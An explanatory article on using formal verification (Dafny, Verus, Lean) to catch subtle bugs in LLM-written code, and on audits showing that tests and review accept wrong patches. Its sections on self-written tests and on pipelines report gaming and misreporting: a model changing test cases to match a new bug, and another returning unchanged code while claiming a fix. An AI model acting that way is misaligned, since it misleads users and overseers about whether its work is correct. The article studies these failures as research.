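# Formal Verification as a Guard Against Hallucinated Bugs in LLM-Generated Code

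## What does it mean to check LLM-written code with a proof?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise description requires, with a machine checking the proof. A test checks the program's result on one input, whereas a proof is based on the program's text and covers every input. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) traces the idea to articles by Alan Turing and John von Neumann in the late 1940s, but tools that can handle large programs are much more recent.

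Most software is still not formally verified, mainly because of the labour involved. CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a proof of its own correctness, needed eight times as many lines of proof as of compiler, according to a post on the blog of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Large language models (LLMs), such as GPT and Claude, change the situation because they write code faster than people can review it and can also attempt the proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "vericoding" for giving a model a formal description of a task and requiring it to return code together with a proof that the code fits the description.

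### The kind of mistake a proof is for

A hallucinated bug is a plausible-looking error that a language model introduces by accident, rather than in an attempt to get past a grader or other check. The word "hallucination" more often suggests cruder mistakes, as when a model imports a package that does not exist or leaves a bracket open. Ordinary tools catch both of these. The installer cannot find the package, unless someone has since registered the name, and the compiler rejects the unclosed bracket. Dafny reports such errors separately from failed verification. Its reference manual assigns exit code 2 to syntax errors and unresolved names or types, and exit code 4 to failed verification, which does not start until the cruder errors are fixed.

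Hallucinated bugs get through all of that. Suppose someone asks a model for a method that returns the largest number in a list, and the model answers with this Dafny code:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
{
  m := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < |xs|
  {
    if xs[k] > m { m := xs[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `seq<int>` is a list of integers, `|xs|` is its length and `:=` assigns a value. The method goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in `m`. On [3, 8, 5] it returns 8. It compiles, never crashes, and passes any test suite that contains only positive numbers. But on [-2, -1] it returns 0, which is not in the list, because `m` starts at 0.

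### Writing down what "largest" means

Nothing can be proved about this method until someone states what it should do. A specification is such a statement in a formal language, and its two basic parts are the precondition, which is what the method may assume about its inputs, and the postcondition, which is what must then hold of its result. Dafny marks them with `requires` and `ensures`:

```dafny
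  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |xs| ==> xs[i] <= m
  ensures m in xs
```

The precondition excludes the empty list, which has no largest element. Callers must satisfy it, so a program that calls `Largest` on a list that might be empty does not verify. The first postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every element, and the second requires it to be one of the elements.

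These two lines allow only one answer. If `m1` and `m2` both satisfy them, then `m1` is in the list, so `m1 <= m2`, and by the same argument `m2 <= m1`, so the two are equal. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a packaged copy of a file from Dafny's test suite, contains the same two postconditions for the same task. It also includes this uniqueness claim as a lemma (a helper theorem), which Dafny proves without help. Both lines are needed. With only the first, the specification would be weak, meaning that some wrong programs, including the method above, would also satisfy it.

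### From the program to formulas

A verifier such as Dafny turns the annotated program into proof obligations, which are formulas that must be true in every case the precondition allows. It generates one for each list access (the index must be in range), each division (the divisor must not be zero), each call (the callee's precondition must hold) and each return (the postconditions must hold).

A verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Dafny's tutorial, *Getting Started with Dafny*, explains that the invariant must hold on entry to the loop and that one pass through the body must preserve it. After the loop, the verifier can reason about the variables the loop changes using only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition has become false.

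Two invariants look natural for the method above:

```dafny
    invariant 0 <= k <= |xs|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k ==> xs[j] <= m
```

The second invariant is that `m` is at least as large as every element examined so far. It holds on entry because `k` is 0 and no elements have been examined, and each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the invariant is now the same as the first postcondition. Dafny therefore proves the first postcondition for the buggy method. This result is correct, because 0 is at least as large as -2 and -1.

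The obligation for `m in xs` is where verification fails. On leaving the loop, the verifier has to show

$$|xs| > 0 \;\land\; k = |xs| \;\land\; (\forall j.\; 0 \le j < k \Rightarrow xs[j] \le m) \;\Rightarrow\; m \in xs$$

and this formula is false for xs = [-2, -1], k = 2, m = 0. Dafny rejects the method and points to the postcondition it could not establish.

One might object that the verifier simply lacked an invariant about membership. Adding `invariant m in xs` moves the failure to the top of the loop, where the cause is easier to see. The trick is to work backwards: a claim about `m` holds after the assignment `m := 0` exactly when the same claim, with 0 written in place of `m`, holds before it. So the entry obligation becomes

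$$|xs| > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \in xs$$

A non-empty list need not contain 0, so the proof fails. This substitution is the basic step of Edsger Dijkstra's weakest-precondition calculus. For a body *b* and a postcondition *Q*, the calculus computes the least demanding condition under which *b* finishes with *Q* true. The verifier must then show that the precondition implies this condition.

The weaker invariant `m == 0 || m in xs` passes both loop checks, but it still allows `m` to be 0 at the exit when 0 is not in `xs`, which is the bug. No true invariant of the loop can imply the postcondition, because the method returns 0 on `[-2, -1]`.

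The correction is to start from the first element:

```dafny
{
  m := xs[0];
  var k := 0;
  while k < |xs|
    invariant 0 <= k <= |xs|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k ==> xs[j] <= m
    invariant m in xs
  {
    if xs[k] > m { m := xs[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

On entry to the loop, Dafny now has to prove that a non-empty list contains its first element, which is true. In each pass, `m` either stays the same or becomes `xs[k]`, so it remains in the list, and when the loop exits, the third invariant is the second postcondition. The precondition also guarantees that the access `xs[0]` is in range. Finally, Dafny has to show that the loop ends. It does this by finding, on its own, a quantity that shrinks with every pass and cannot fall below zero, `|xs| - k`.

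### What the solver can and cannot answer

Dafny passes such formulas to Z3, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, to determine whether they are true. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, also uses Z3. Given a formula with unknowns, the solver looks for values that make the formula true, using built-in rules for integers, arrays and similar objects (the "theories").

To prove an obligation, the verifier sends its negation to a solver. If the solver returns "unsat", no values make the negation true, so the obligation holds in every case. If it returns "sat", it has found a counterexample, a set of values that break the obligation. The solver can also return "unknown". According to the Dafny manual, it usually does this instead of returning "sat" when a formula contains "for all" statements, and it also returns a set of values that it could not rule out. Dafny prints these values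 as a counterexample, but the manual advises treating them as a hint.

The running example shows the reason for that caution. If the line `invariant m in xs` is deleted from the corrected method, the code still returns the right answer for every non-empty list, but Dafny rejects it at the same postcondition where it rejected the buggy method. The exit obligation is identical to the earlier one, so the values xs = [-2, -1] and m = 0 still falsify it. The corrected method never reaches that state, but without the invariant, nothing in the formula excludes it.

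A verifier's error message normally means only that a property was not proved, not that it was proved wrong. Dafny's *Release Notes* record that, since version 4.2.0, the tool's messages have moved from "might not hold" towards "could not prove", which is more accurate. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six reasons why GNATprove, the company's Ada verifier, may leave a check unproved, and wrong code is one of them. The others are a wrong assertion, missing assertions about the program's behaviour, limits of the tool's model, a timeout, and a prover too weak to find the proof.

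Some of these failures are easy to run into. When a verifier checks a call to a method, it uses only the method's specification. If the specification of an absolute-value method guarantees only that the result is at least 0, Dafny cannot prove that `Abs(3)` is 3, even though the code returns 3. Arithmetic can also cause failures. Clearing the lowest bit of a 32-bit number never makes it larger, and Dafny can prove this when it compares the numbers as bit strings. It cannot prove the same fact when the numbers are converted back to integers, as Dafny's guide to optimizing verification shows. The guide also warns that a proof that succeeds today may fail after a small change elsewhere, because the solver makes arbitrary choices during its search, and even the names and order of definitions can influence them.

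Better engineering can reduce this problem but not remove it. The basic reason, given in Verus' *SMT solving and automation*, is that the task is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every formula a program might produce. Verus therefore limits how much work Z3 may do and counts reaching the limit as a failure.

A program can fail verification solely because it lacks a hint. dafny-annotator, a tool that uses language models to supply such hints, was tested on 326 existing programs stripped of their annotations, as the Dafny blog post reports. Of these, 83, or about a quarter, then failed to verify, though their code and specifications were unchanged. The programs came from public repositories, and the share could well be higher for harder code.

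Proving a program wrong, rather than just failing to prove it correct, requires an input on which it misbehaves. Huang and colleagues automate the search for such inputs in Eiffel, a language with built-in contracts. One of their examples is also a routine that finds the maximum of an array, with a loop that stops one element too early. Their prover reported only that a postcondition might be violated. The solver's first counterexample was an array of 11,800 elements. Their tool shrank it to two elements, 0 and 1, and turned it into a runnable test, which failed and so proved the program incorrect. In a preliminary evaluation on 20 programs, most of the generated tests likewise failed. A small share passed, usually because the code did what the programmer had intended but the specification was incomplete.

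An output is undecided if its code is proved neither correct nor incorrect within the budget. A proof requirement accepts code only with an accepted proof, so it rejects undecided code along with incorrect code. The number of rejected programs can therefore exceed the number of bugs caught.

### Lean and Rocq

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) divide the labour differently. Both are proof assistants: the user writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. In Dafny and Verus the code, the specification and the hints for the solver sit together in one method. In Lean the program is a definition, and its correctness is a separate theorem about that definition. For the running example the theorem could begin like this:

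```lean
theorem largest_spec (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) :
    largest xs ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ largest xs
```

The hypothesis `h` serves as the precondition, and the second line combines the two postconditions. In a complete file, the proof comes next. People and models usually write it with tactics, which are commands that break a goal into simpler ones or finish it. Each tactic produces a piece of a formal proof object, and the kernel, which does nothing else, checks the finished object against the rules of Lean's logic. A faulty tactic can therefore waste the user's time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, as Lean's reference manual points out.

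The kernel is also small enough that other people can write their own, so someone who doubts one checker can run another. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, written in Lean itself. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original C++ checker.

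When a proof fails in Lean, the user sees a goal that the tactics have not closed. Had the model written the buggy method in Lean, the proof would stall on the one-element list [x] with the goal `max 0 x = x`. This goal is false when `x` is negative, which shows the user the bug. But a stuck proof of correct code also ends in an open goal, perhaps because the proof's author chose a poor strategy or overlooked a lemma, so an unfinished Lean proof, like a Dafny error, does not refute the code. Refuting it in Lean requires proving the opposite theorem, for instance that `largest [-2, -1]` is not a member of [-2, -1]. An author can also leave a proof unfinished on purpose by writing `sorry`, which fills any gap, so anyone who checks model-written proofs has to search for that word, as Bursuc and colleagues did.

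Rocq takes the same approach as Lean, and CompCert is its best-known demonstration. The user is responsible for the whole proof, whereas Dafny leaves most of it to Z3. The two families overlap, though. Solvers usually cannot do proofs by induction, so in Verus the programmer writes those as recursive functions. Lean's stated goal is to combine a small kernel with automation like that of SMT solvers.

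### What an accepted proof guarantees

When Dafny accepts the corrected `Largest`, it has proved that for every non-empty list of integers, the method finishes without a runtime error and returns a value that is in the list and at least as large as every element. More generally, every input that satisfies the precondition leads to a result that satisfies the postcondition. This guarantee is called total correctness when it also covers termination, and Dafny provides it except for loops that the programmer has specifically exempted.

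A proof guarantees only that the code meets its specification. The proof of `Largest` does not cover speed or memory use, or whether the user wanted the largest number in the first place. The guarantee also depends on the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted, from the checker and the compiler to the hardware. Lean's guidance on validating proofs separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to mislead. Hallucinated bugs are accidental errors, so they belong with the honest attempts, and deliberately misleading proofs are less of a concern.

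A wrong loop invariant can at worst make the proof fail, because the verifier proves each invariant before relying on it. (Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, so a proof requirement has to forbid it in model-written code.) But a wrong postcondition can pass, because the verifier checks only that the code meets it. Someone who receives `Largest` with its accepted proof can therefore skip the loop and its invariants, but has to read the `requires` line and the two `ensures` lines and decide whether they describe what was wanted.

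## Why do tests and code review accept wrong code written by language models?

Most developers accept a model's code once it passes the tests and someone has read it, without asking for a proof. The first version of `Largest`, which fails only on lists whose elements are all negative, could easily pass both checks.

### The odds of missing a rare error

Suppose a program gives the wrong result on a share ε of its possible inputs, and a tester draws *k* inputs at random from the same pool. Each draw misses the error with probability 1 − ε. If the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

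$$P(\text{all } k \text{ tests pass}) = (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate this for ε = 0.0001 and k = 1,000 and get about 0.905, so the wrong program passes all thousand tests roughly nine times out of ten. For small ε the formula is close to $e^{-\varepsilon k}$, so only the product εk matters. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% requires an εk of about 3, which here means 30,000 tests.

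The chance that a passing program is wrong depends both on how often wrong programs pass the tests and on how many programs were wrong to begin with. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and 20 of them have an error so rare that the tests miss it about 90% of the time. About 18 of those 20 pass, along with the 80 correct programs, so about 18% of the passing programs are wrong, compared with 20% before testing.

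The formula can mislead in both directions because ε depends on where the inputs come from as well as on the program. If each integer is equally likely to be positive or negative, one in 1,024 ten-integer lists is all negative, and a thousand random lists miss the bug in `Largest` about 38% of the time. With lists of twenty integers, they miss it 99.9% of the time. But a tester who thinks to try an all-negative list finds the bug in one test, while no number of all-positive lists will reveal it.

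Testers choose their inputs instead of sampling them, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that their formula does not describe this practice. Choosing inputs well raises the effective ε for the kinds of bug the tester has in mind, but not for other kinds. One of their examples is the binary search in Java's standard library, which computed a midpoint as `(lo + hi) / 2`. The sum overflowed on very large arrays, and the bug survived for nearly a decade because nobody had tested the code on an array that large.

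The formula also assumes that whoever wrote the code did not adapt it to the tests. A coding agent breaks that assumption when it edits the code until a failing test passes, so the pass is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

### How often stronger tests overturn a pass

Researchers have measured how much passing code is wrong mainly by writing better tests for existing benchmarks. HumanEval, an early benchmark, has 164 short Python tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per task, then altered these automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating a list item, to get roughly a thousand more. For every input, they compared the output of the model's code with that of a reference solution. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, or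 from 145 tasks to 125, so about one in seven of the solutions that passed the original tests was wrong.

One of their examples is a typical hallucinated bug. The task was to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order in Python. The elements happened to come out in the right order on the original test inputs, so the function passed.

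The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues cut their suite from 764 tests per task to about 16, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. But when they chose tests solely to run every branch of the code, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its original result. A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault if the input happens to give the right answer.

HumanEval tasks are a few lines long. SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for larger code, has 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. A model must write a patch (a set of edits) that resolves the issue, and the benchmark checks the patch with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared 251 passing GPT-4 patches by hand with the developers' fixes. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another 9 changed different files or functions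 from the developers' fix. They attributed all 78 (31%) to weak tests, although a fix in a different place is not necessarily wrong.

They also found 82 patches for issues whose text or comments already contained the solution. GPT-4's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% when they excluded these patches as well as those that passed because of weak tests, so weak tests alone do not explain the fall. Copying a correct solution inflates the benchmark score, but the code still works.

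Comparing patches by hand is slow, so *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for differences. GPT-4o wrote new tests, a program ran them on both the human fix and the model's patch, and two of the researchers examined the cases where the results differed. In one case, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The model's patch passed the original test, in which both x and y had missing values, but crashed when only x did.

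UTBoost found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that software engineers had vetted, and for 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches in Verified (15.7%) and 170 of 599 in Lite (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages do not apply to the benchmarks as a whole, because they cover only tasks with inadequate tests. Yu and colleagues report a total of 345 wrong patches, which also includes patches they caught by repairing the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs.

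*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested 11,041 passing patches by the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code that each human fix affected. It then wrote deliberately wrong variants of the fix that still passed the tests, and added new tests to catch them. The resulting tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), whereas UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

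The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. Only one had an off-by-one error. The typical mistake was therefore misunderstanding what the code had to do, which is harder to spot than a wrong loop bound.

The twentyfold gap between the two sets of tests shows how much the measured error rate depends on the effort put into finding errors. The higher figure is not necessarily an underestimate, because stricter tests can also reject correct code. SWE-ABS initially had tests that did this for 53 of the 500 tasks. The researchers corrected them by hand before computing the final results. Excluding those tasks instead gives 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%.

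Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified and generated tests on which the patch and the human fix behaved differently. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches, but when they examined 77 of these patches by hand, they judged only 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. Existing tests would have caught some of the errors. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, and 7.8% of passing patches failed when the researchers ran the rest of the project's tests.

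A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and 2025 were wrong. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what the request meant. One SWE-ABS task, from the web framework Django, is to pass a database password through an environment variable. The human fix first converts the password to a string, but twenty-five patches don't, and they fail if the password is a number. The issue, as Yu and colleagues present it, does not mention passwords that are not strings, so it arguably left open whether a patch had to handle them.

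### When no test covers the change

Many real code changes come without tests, unlike the issues in SWE-bench. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 212 changes from eight open-source C projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Most were bug fixes of a few lines, and each changed only one function. A model received the file and the developers' description of the change, and had one attempt at making it. The researchers then ran the project's test suite if it had one. Two PhD students independently judged every patch, partly by tracing inputs that had triggered the original bug.

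GPT-4o's patches passed the project's test suite in 124 of the 143 cases where the researchers could run one. Yet across the seven projects with a test suite (the eighth has none), the students judged only 60 of its patches correct, so at least 64 of the 124 passing patches were wrong. On FFmpeg, all 56 tested patches passed, but at most 10 were correct.

Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The test suite then checks only that everything else still works, so a patch that does nothing passes.

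The study sorts wrong patches into five categories, whether or not they passed the tests. Of GPT-4o's 143 wrong patches:

- 76 attempted the change but got it wrong
- 29 used names that do not exist in the project, so they did not compile
- 15 changed nothing
- 14 fixed the problem in some of the necessary places but not all
- 9 deleted unrelated code

A compiler rejects the 29, but the other kinds can all pass a test suite that was not written for the change. In one partial fix, GPT-4o repaired only one of the two paths on which a function leaked memory. In another case, it returned the code unchanged, along with a claim that it had fixed the bug.

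These rates are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other two models in the study are small enough to run on a laptop, and some of the descriptions were as short as "Fix a use after free". The weakness in the test suites does not depend on the model, however, because a suite with no test for the change can pass whether or not the code fixes the bug.

### What reviewers miss

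Code review is supposed to catch what tests miss. These audits provide only indirect evidence about review, because none measured how often reviewers who must approve a model's patch spot errors in it.

A case from Wang and colleagues shows why it can be difficult to judge a patch by reading it. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were ordinary integers. The error occurred because the function that extracts the imaginary part returns something Python treats as true whenever evaluation is off. An agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off. The patch removed the error and looks sensible, but it lets SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. The researchers could not tell whether the patch was wrong by comparing it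 with the correct one, and had to look up two functions defined elsewhere in the library. A test with an imaginary coordinate exposed the difference immediately.

People also overlook errors in short, self-contained code. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions published with HumanEval. One of the defective solutions checks whether a date is valid, but it is missing a pair of brackets, so Python applies a 30-day limit to every month and the function rejects 31 December. The task's tests did not catch the error either.

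The history of SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 developers review tasks before selecting the final 500. UTBoost still found 26 inadequate test suites among them, and SWE-ABS later rejected previously passing patches on 251 tasks. But the developers were mainly looking for unclear issues and overly strict tests, so these findings do not show how well they would have spotted a wrong patch.

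Results from the SWE-ABS pipeline hint that models also miss problems when they act as reviewers. In one step, a model looks for tests that are tied too closely to the human fix and rewrites them. In a later step, three models vote on whether a variant of the fix is equivalent to it, so that the pipeline can loosen any test that rejects an equivalent variant. The over-strict tests on 53 tasks got past both steps, and the researchers found them by hand. This failure rate is for one kind of review on one kind of material, and it may not carry over to reviewing patches.

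### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Coding agents often write their own tests. A test consists of an input and an expected result, and a model can get either wrong for the same reason it got the code wrong. If it did not account for negative numbers in `Largest`, it may leave them out of the tests too. Misreading the request is worse. If the model interprets "largest" as largest in absolute value, it writes code that returns -5 for [-5, 3] and a test that expects -5. The code passes, and it would also pass more tests based on the same misreading.

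The HumanEval experiment suggests that test inputs are the smaller problem. ChatGPT supplied the initial inputs for the expanded tests, which exposed enough mistakes in its own code to lower its score from 73.2% to 63.4%. But ChatGPT had seen the reference solution when it proposed those inputs, and the expected results came from that solution. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can test its own code unaided.

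Having a different model write the tests may help less than hoped. When Liu and colleagues reduced their test suite, the most effective single criterion was to keep tests that had caught other models' wrong solutions. Tests selected this way, without using GPT-4's own failures, lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%, nearly as far as the full suite did. Different models evidently tend to fail on the same inputs, but the experiment did not address whether they also overlook the same inputs when writing tests.

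UTBoost and SWE-ABS also depend on a human fix for the correct behaviour, and Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation of SWE-ABS. New code has no such reference, so a person or a model has to work out the expected results from the request itself.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject code that does what was asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or task description for 59.4% of the tasks. This implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, about 16%, are flawed. The 59.4% figure does not estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose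 tasks that the model had trouble with.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a detail of the human fix. One task is to make Pylint, a code checker, use Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers added in their fix but the task description does not mention. A correct solution that lacks this function fails before any test of its behaviour runs.

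In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the task does not describe. For example, the developers of SymPy fixed three bugs in one function with a single change. The task based on that change describes only one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed the tests.

When tests are this strict, a pass can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not specify. The model passed because its reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around the relevant version. A programmer working only from the description would not have had that information.

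OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A patch can therefore fail a stricter test without being wrong, so someone still has to compare the patch with the request, as Wang and colleagues did for their sample of 77.

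## How does a pipeline turn a request into code with a checked proof?

A pipeline, the program that runs the language model and the verifier in turn, needs a specification before it can prove anything. A person supplies the specification, or the model derives it from the request. The model then writes the code, along with the invariants and lemmas that the proof needs. The verifier either accepts the file or returns errors for the model to repair.

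### From a request to a compiled program

*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) presents a chatbot that covers all of these stages. Its main example is a request for an efficient Python function that computes the "Fibfib" sequence. The first three terms, numbered from 0, are 0, 0 and 1, and each later term is the sum of the three before it. The request includes a few test cases, such as term 5 being equal to 4.

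When a model wrote the Python directly, its loop kept the latest three terms and updated them correctly, but the function returned the oldest of them instead of the newest, so the result was wrong for every n above 2. The test cases expose this bug. When Li and colleagues told the model that the tests had failed, it sometimes corrected the code, but occasionally it added a new bug and changed the test cases to match.

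In the chatbot, the request first becomes a specification, which the model writes in Dafny. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```dafny
function fibfibFunc(n: int): int
  requires n >= 0
{
  if n <= 1 then 0
  else if n == 2 then 1
  else fibfibFunc(n-1) + fibfibFunc(n-2) + fibfibFunc(n-3)
}

method fibfib(n: int) returns (result: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures result == fibfibFunc(n)
```

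The function defines the sequence just as the request does. It would be slow to run because it recomputes the same terms, but it is easy to check by eye. The method is the fast version that the user wants, and its postcondition requires it to return the same result as the function.

The user never sees any Dafny. The chatbot describes the specification in plain language, and the user corrects it until both sides agree. To check the description, a model reconstructs a Dafny program from it alone, and the chatbot compares the result with the original. This check can fail because a model also makes the comparison. The specification may also contain very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this pipeline with a newer model and found that about nine in ten of the programs that Dafny accepted had no postcondition.

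Next, the model takes the agreed specification and returns a method body with its invariants, for example:

```dafny
{
  if n <= 1 { return 0; }
  var a, b, c := 0, 0, 1;
  var k := 2;
  while k < n
    invariant 2 <= k <= n
    invariant a == fibfibFunc(k-2) && b == fibfibFunc(k-1) && c == fibfibFunc(k)
  {
    a, b, c := b, c, a + b + c;
    k := k + 1;
  }
  return c;
}
```

The second invariant is that `a`, `b` and `c` are the terms numbered k − 2, k − 1 and k. When the loop ends, k equals n, so `c` is the term the user asked for. Harder programs also need lemmas, which the model writes and proves in the same file.

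The complete file then goes to the verifier. Dafny translates it into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification, and then into formulas for Z3 (*From Natural Language to Verified Code*, 2026). It returns either a success message or a list of failed obligations with their locations in the file.

Once the method is verified, the chatbot compiles it to Python and adds tests that compare it with the slow function. The compiled code needs a Dafny support library and is awkward to read, so the chatbot has a model tidy it up. Nothing checks that the tidied code is equivalent, so the proof no longer covers the code the user receives. If the model cannot find a proof, Li and colleagues suggest falling back on ordinary Python. This solves more tasks, but drops the proof requirement for those where a proof was hardest to find.

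### The repair loop

Models rarely write a complete proof at the first attempt. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, had models add proofs to existing Rust code from operating systems, storage systems and similar software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed only one run of the verifier in 3% of the tasks it solved, and in one case it succeeded after 50 runs. Pipelines therefore repeat the last few stages until the proof succeeds or the budget runs out:

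```text
spec  := the agreed specification (frozen)
notes := empty

repeat up to N times:
    file := model(request, spec, notes)     # code, invariants, lemmas
    if file changes spec or uses a banned construct:
        add the offending lines to notes
    else:
        errors := verifier(file)
        if errors is empty:
            return ACCEPTED, file
        add errors to notes

if a search finds an allowed input on which the last code breaks spec:
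    return REFUTED, input
return UNDECIDED
```

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) sets N at 20. On each attempt, the model gets its previous file and the resulting errors in full, along with a summary of the lessons from all earlier attempts, which a separate model call rewrites each time. On the paper's benchmark of competition problems, the loop verified 56% of the tasks, compared with 12% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5.

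AxDafny, like many pipelines, leaves out the final search and reports only whether the proof succeeded. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of it. The paper's pipeline has a model translate existing Scala backend code into Lean and write theorems about how the code should behave. If a model cannot prove a theorem within a set number of rounds, it tries to prove the negation. A proof of the negation counts as a confirmed bug, and if both attempts fail, an engineer takes over. "Confirmed" is a little strong, because a model also wrote the translation and the theorem, and either could contain the error.

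When a pipeline refuses code, refuted code needs a fix, while undecided code may need only a better proof.

### Verifier errors and failing tests

Suppose the Dafny method ended with `return a`, which is the mistake in the Python version. The test for term 5 would then give 1 instead of 4, which shows that the code is wrong but not where. Dafny proves both invariants but reports that it cannot prove the postcondition at `return a`, so the loop is fine. The invariant also gives the fix, because it states that `c` is term k. Dafny finds the mistake without anyone having to work out that term 5 is 4 or think of testing a number above 2.

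The feedback is this precise only if the model has written the right invariants. If they are missing, Dafny reports the same error for correct code, as it did for `Largest` without its third invariant. A model that treats every verifier error as a bug may therefore rewrite correct code that only needed a hint. A failing test is better evidence of a bug, provided its expected result is right.

Verifier errors also help a pipeline choose which unfinished attempt to continue. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, give a model a Verus specification and have it write code and proof together. AlphaVerus first samples up to 256 candidates. If none verifies, it starts a tree search in which each branch is a revised version of an earlier program. It scores a program *y* by

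$$s(y) = \frac{n_{\text{ver}} - \alpha\, n_{\text{err}} - \beta\, n_{\text{warn}}}{n_{\text{ver}} + n_{\text{unver}}}$$

where $n_{\text{ver}}$ and $n_{\text{unver}}$ are the numbers of functions that verify and that do not, $n_{\text{err}}$ and $n_{\text{warn}}$ are the numbers of errors and warnings, and α and β set the penalties. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − α)/3. The search spends more of its budget on programs with higher scores. The number of passed tests could serve as a score too, but a weaker one, since each test covers only one input.

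The dafny-annotator tool uses the same feedback in smaller steps, as the post on Dafny's blog explains. A model proposes five annotations, and the tool tries each one at every point in the method where the syntax allows it. The tool keeps the first annotation that Dafny can prove, even if the method as a whole still fails verification.

However, counting errors can be a misleading way to judge progress. VeruSAGE, the agent that Yang and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, sometimes splits a claim into cases, which can replace one failed obligation with several easier ones. It therefore accepts a higher error count after a split, as long as the original error is gone and no new ones appear elsewhere. According to *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), progress is easier to judge in Lean and Rocq because each tactic changes the goal, and one can compare the goal before and after.

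### Who writes what

Pipelines differ mainly in what people supply and how much the models have to write. The table covers the systems above, VCG (Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline), and a Lean agent from Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

| System | People supply | Models write | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVerus, Yang and colleagues | Rust code and specification | Verus proof | Draft, refinement, then about ten repair agents, one per type of error |
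| VeruSAGE, Yang and colleagues | Rust code and specification | Verus proof | A planner that chooses among more than 16 agents |
| AlphaVerus, Aggarwal and colleagues | Specification | Rust code and Verus proof | Sampling, then tree search |
| AxDafny, Breen and colleagues | Request and specification | Dafny code and proof | Proposer, reviewer and memory |
| Chatbot, Li and colleagues | Request | Dafny specification, code and proof | One model, with the user's approval of the specification; compiles to Python |
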